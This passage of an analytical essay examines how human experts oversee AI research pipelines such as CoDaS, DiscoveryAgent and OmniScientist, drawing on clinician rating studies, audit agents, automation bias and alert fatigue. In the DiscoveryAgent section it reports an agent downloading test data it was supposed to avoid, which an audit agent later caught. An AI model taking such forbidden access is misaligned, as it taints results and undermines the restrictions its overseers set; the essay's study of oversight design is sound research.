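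The 77% applies only to clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement among strongly confident judgments was 68%. A pipeline that pauses for one expert's first impression may therefore get an unreliable answer. Asking two experts to discuss the result and state their confidence might work better.

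A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that the test was unfair to both sides, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. However, general ability didn't help much. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The benchmark also can't show who was right when a model and the researchers disagreed, because nobody carried out the proposed research.

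Models do much better when a flaw is definite. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiments from published papers and made a second version of each with a methodological flaw. Claude Opus 5 identified the sound version 77.9% of the time. A human check suggested that only about 86% of the pairs were valid, so the model may have been fairly close to the highest achievable score. The remaining errors still matter for triggers, because the models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and a study with a leak can easily look like that.

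*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing models and human experts needed to reach a given score on eight AI research problems, where results determined the score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If that holds elsewhere, an expert can help less when a search has stalled but its score is trustworthy than when the meaning of a result is in doubt. However, eight AI research problems are weak evidence about biomarkers, where a clinician may know of a measurement that isn't in the data.

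## Whether the expert really decides what a result means

A clinician may know something that the data don't show, but that knowledge helps only if it can change the pipeline's result. Kim and colleagues want CoDaS's triggers to "preserve expert interpretive authority", meaning the right to decide what a result means and whether anyone may claim it. Yet when a result looks too good, the orchestrator prompts the clinician only for "interpretative guidance". The published design doesn't specify what happens if the clinician answers that the result is worthless.

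### The parts of interpretive authority

Suppose the blood-marker search pauses and asks the kidney specialist about molecule M. To really decide what the result means, she has to see the evidence, including the 97% score and where the samples came from, and understand it well enough to notice that the patients were already on treatment. She also has to be able to stop the claim. The system has to record her answer and reasons, or the writing agent may leave them out and no reader will know that she objected.

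*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, divides the oversight of AI agents slightly differently. Its four components are knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it goes wrong. Observation corresponds to seeing the evidence, while control and intervention correspond to changing the outcome. Knowledge requires more than understanding the evidence, because it covers the agent as well as the science. A kidney specialist who gets a question from a pipeline she has never used probably knows nothing about how the pipeline tends to fail. Recording is not one of the components, although the report recommends that organisations secure access to an agent's logs before adopting the agent.

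In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided intervention and sometimes control, and paid less attention to the other two. A confirmation button is easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh warn that the people who press such buttons can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that arose elsewhere. Keeping a record can make this worse, because an entry stating that a clinician approved a marker looks the same whether she examined the data for an hour or read one sentence about it.

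Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how little an expert can tell from a result alone. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but an agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. If the system had asked a biologist whether the speeds were plausible, the biologist would have correctly said yes, and the error in the method could have gone unnoticed.

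Showing the expert everything doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A more useful kind of evidence is a plot that one of the laboratory's researchers used to check an analysis of walking flies, which shows the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. An expert can see at a glance whether the legs alternate, as they should. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But the expert would probably not notice from the plot that every label was off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

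### Giving the decision force

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the scientist control between rounds of research. In each round, agents test one hypothesis on their own. The system then proposes candidate hypotheses for the next round, and the scientist can select one, edit it, ask for new ones or write a replacement. The system pauses at these fixed points rather than in response to something that happens during a round.

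The scientist's choices clearly affect what the system does. In a project to predict the effects of protein mutations, a scientist steered one run towards learning directly from measured effects, while an unsteered run combined existing predictors. The steered run's median correlation with the laboratory measurements was 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the unsteered run, and it did better on 134 of 217 datasets. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference may be due to chance. The scientist was also choosing a direction for the research, not deciding what a finding meant.

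It also matters whether the system can return to an earlier state. DiscoveryAgent saves its code, data and reasoning as it works, and a separate program called an audit agent answers the scientist's questions about them. In one case, an audit agent found that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round when this happened. Queen and colleagues restored the state from the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. Without saved states, they would have had to start over or add a warning to the report.

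The audit agent can also help people understand the evidence. Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper about one of the system's runs and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and the code found one planted error between them. The four who also had the audit agent and the run's records found an average of 3.5 each. The difference is large, but the groups are tiny, and the planted errors were contradictions between the paper and the code or logs, which a program with access to both should be good at finding. M is a different kind of error, since the paper and the records would both show it sorting 97% of the samples correctly. The reviewers with the audit agent also submitted 19 findings that matched no planted error, though some may have been real problems.

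*OmniScientist* (2025) focuses more on recording the decision. In its protocol, an agent can ask a person to review a piece of work and then waits for the reply. An approval includes a code that identifies the exact version the person approved, so it shouldn't apply to a later draft the person hasn't seen. A rejection includes a reason, and the system keeps approvals and rejections in a lasting record of who contributed what.

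The effect of a rejection is less clear. *OmniScientist* states in one passage that a rejection triggers reflection, a new plan or a repeat of the work, but in another only that it "can". Even if it always does, the agent might come back with the same claim and a better argument for it. A rejection would have more force if the writing agent had to leave the claim out until the expert withdrew the objection, or had to print the objection next to the claim. The paper's test of collaboration doesn't show what a rejection does, because its ten participants worked with a language model on exam questions and did not have to reject a scientific finding.

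| System | What the expert sees | What the expert can change | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | Candidates, but no raw data or measures of model performance | Can offer guidance, with no stated power to block a claim | Test results and verdicts on candidates |
| DiscoveryAgent | All code, data and reasoning, with an audit agent to search them | The next hypothesis, or a return to an earlier state | Every action the agents take |
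| OmniScientist | The work that an agent submits for review | Can approve, reject or choose between options | The decision, the reason for a rejection and the version approved |

### What twelve clinicians made of the markers

The best evidence of how doctors judge such results comes from the 12 clinicians who rated CoDaS's candidate markers. They gave their ratings after the runs had finished, so their answers could not affect the runs. Each clinician rated 16 candidates and one control, the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol, which CoDaS had rejected as adding little. The 204 reviews took about seven minutes each. The clinicians scored every marker from 1 to 5 on seven questions, such as whether the association was genuine, whether it added to existing markers, and whether they would act on it for an individual patient.

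On average, the clinicians rated the markers 3.69 for being genuine, but only 2.37 for added value and 2.34 for confidence to act. They gave the control the highest rating of all for being genuine, 4.83, but only 1.50 for added value, which shows that they could tell these questions apart. A system that asks the expert only whether a result is plausible would therefore get a favourable answer about a marker that adds little.

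The clinicians' validity ratings correlated at 0.67 with the confidence tiers that CoDaS had assigned. Kim and colleagues present this as agreement between the system and the clinicians, who couldn't see the tiers. But the tiers, which run from "established" to "emerging", describe how much earlier evidence exists for a marker, so the correlation may partly reflect doctors' trust in markers they have already heard of. The ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.77, with the size of the association, which the clinicians could see on the screen.

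Individual clinicians often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for a single rater ranged from 0.34 for confidence to act to 0.53 for ease of measurement, and was 0.43 for validity, all below the usual minimum of 0.667. The average of all 12 clinicians' ratings was much more reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 to 0.95, though this measure doesn't count it as disagreement when some raters are stricter than others.

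A pipeline wouldn't need all 12 to get a fairly stable average. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The intraclass correlation for a single clinician's validity rating is 0.47, so averaging the ratings of three clinicians would raise reliability to 0.73, and averaging four would raise it to 0.78. At seven minutes each, asking four would take about half an hour of clinicians' time.

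### The objection that only one clinician raised

An average rating can also hide one expert's objection. The leading depression marker, how much a person's sleep duration varies, passed all 11 of CoDaS's checks and had an average validity rating of 4.17. Eleven clinicians gave it a 4 or a 5. The twelfth gave it a 1 because one of the eight questions behind the depression score is about sleep. People who sleep badly score higher on that question, so a sleep measurement would correlate with the total score even if it were unrelated to the other symptoms. This is a milder version of the squared-glucose problem, in which the input was part of the outcome. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern in their discussion of the marker.

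If the pipeline had asked one of these 12 clinicians at random, it would have had about an 8% chance of getting the objection. Asking three would have raised the chance to 25%, and asking six to 50%. Because these figures rest on a single objector, the share of all such clinicians who would object could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 38%. Some of the other 11 may also have noticed the overlap and considered the association genuine anyway.

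Even so, a trigger that consults one person will often miss a fault that another would have seen. Asking more people and averaging their scores doesn't fix this. Without the objector, the average would have been 4.45 instead of 4.17, and nobody would investigate a marker because of a difference that small. Averaging works well for ranking markers, but to find faults, the pipeline should collect written reasons and follow up any specific objection, even if only one person raises it.

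Choosing a clinician from the right specialty may help more than adding clinicians. Nine of the 17 associations concerned depression or related symptoms, but the panel had only one psychiatric specialist. Kim and colleagues don't identify the objector's specialty. Someone who uses depression questionnaires every week would presumably be more likely to notice the overlap, but CoDaS's trigger specifies only a "medical professional".

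### Whether the expert should see the score

CoDaS's review boundary keeps performance figures from influencing an expert's suggestions. This influence is a real risk when the expert gets repeated feedback. Suppose a clinician suggests 20 useless features and sees the result of each. If each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The clinician would then probably suggest more like it.

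An expert who can't see the score can still make some objections, but not others. The panel's sleep objection required only knowledge of the questionnaire. But the clinicians also rejected a marker from the student cohort, the duration of incoming phone calls in the evening, which had the lowest validity rating of all, 1.75. Its correlation with depression was −0.145 in the data used to find it and +0.435 in the held-out data. Several clinicians pointed out this reversal, so they must have known both results.

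An expert whom CoDaS consulted during the run might not have seen the held-out figure, only CoDaS's reasonable-sounding explanation that shorter evening calls reflect social withdrawal. CoDaS itself had flagged this marker as unstable, but in other cases the expert may be the only safeguard.

The boundary is also stricter for the clinician than for the system. GapChecker, the module that decides whether to keep refining features, considers gains in model performance, and the language models have access to summary statistics such as the direction of a correlation. Information about the target therefore already influences the search, and hiding performance from the clinician blocks only one of several ways it can do so.

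The two sides of this argument mostly concern different triggers. When a search has stalled, the expert proposes new features, and knowing the scores could do harm. When a result looks too good, the expert has to decide whether to believe it, and the score is part of the evidence. Removing a suspicious feature will usually lower the reported performance, so it is unlikely to make the system look better than it is. A designer could show the expert the score when asking whether to believe a result, then bar that expert from proposing features for the rest of the run. If the project has enough data, the designer could instead let the expert see everything and then test the final result on people whose data nobody has used.

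### Ignored warnings and accepted mistakes

Hospitals have long experience with software that interrupts experts. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of alerts, and that about half of the overrides examined were appropriate. A high override rate therefore doesn't mean that clinicians are careless, but the inappropriate overrides are a concern.

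Part of the problem is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings as they get more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same patient visit.

Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people accept a machine's advice when they should question it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

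For a research trigger, automation bias is probably the greater danger. A well-chosen trigger should fire much less often than a drug alert and be right more often. In the invented screen of 1,000 markers, four fifths of the candidates that passed the threshold were false. But when the system pauses, it shows the expert a finding it has already produced, and perhaps an explanation too. Kim and colleagues warn that CoDaS's accounts of biological mechanisms can appear authoritative even when they are only after-the-fact rationalisations.

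One precaution is to ask for the expert's own explanation before showing the system's. The mammography results suggest that seniority helps but is not enough. Half of the CoDaS panel had five years or less of clinical experience after qualifying, so a pipeline that consults whichever doctor is available may well get someone fairly junior. A more reliable pipeline could make the problem worse. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

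An expert may also accept an audit agent's advice too easily. In Queen and colleagues' test, though, one reviewer disputed a numerical error that the audit agent had reported. The reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. That reviewer had access to the evidence and could argue from it, which an expert behind CoDaS's review boundary often couldn't do.

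### Asking for a test instead of a verdict

Experts given more authority may use it to defend what they already believe. The CoDaS panel's ratings hint at this. HDL cholesterol and the ratio of two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, had almost equally strong correlations with insulin resistance (0.380 and 0.375, ignoring the sign). The clinicians gave HDL, which is familiar from routine blood tests, a validity rating of 4.75, and the enzyme ratio, which CoDaS labels "emerging", a rating of 4.00. Earlier studies are a good reason to believe a result, so the difference isn't necessarily prejudice. But a true finding that contradicts those studies would start at a disadvantage.

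The pipeline can reduce this danger by asking the expert what they would expect to see if the result were an artefact, and what test would tell the difference, instead of asking whether the result is true. For M, the kidney specialist could suggest measuring the molecule in patients who haven't started treatment. For the sleep marker, the objector could suggest leaving the sleep question out of the depression score and recalculating the correlation, which needs no new participants if the researchers kept the answers to the individual questions. If the correlation stayed near 0.25, the objection would be much weaker, and if it fell close to zero, the other 11 clinicians would have been too generous. Kim and colleagues call for studies that separate sleep from the other symptoms, but they don't report this calculation.

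One clinician in 12 is enough to request a test, provided that the test needs few resources and the objection is specific. A sceptic can then delay a result but can't block it by opinion alone, and an enthusiast can't get it accepted without the test. The expert should write down in advance which outcome would count against the result, as Zhang and colleagues' robot-training pipeline did with its own predictions. Otherwise either side could reinterpret the test afterwards.

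This approach has limits. A determined sceptic can keep asking for more tests, so someone has to set a budget. Some tests take years, and the report would have to label the marker unconfirmed until they are finished. A test also addresses only the doubts somebody has thought of. If no clinician knows that M comes from a drug, none will ask for samples from untreated patients.

A test also can't settle every question about a result. The clinicians gave their lowest ratings to whether they would act on a marker, whether it added anything to existing ones and whether it would change their advice to patients. Data can help answer those questions, for example by showing how much a marker improves on a cheaper one. But clinicians and their patients should still decide whether the improvement is worth an extra appointment or a false scare.
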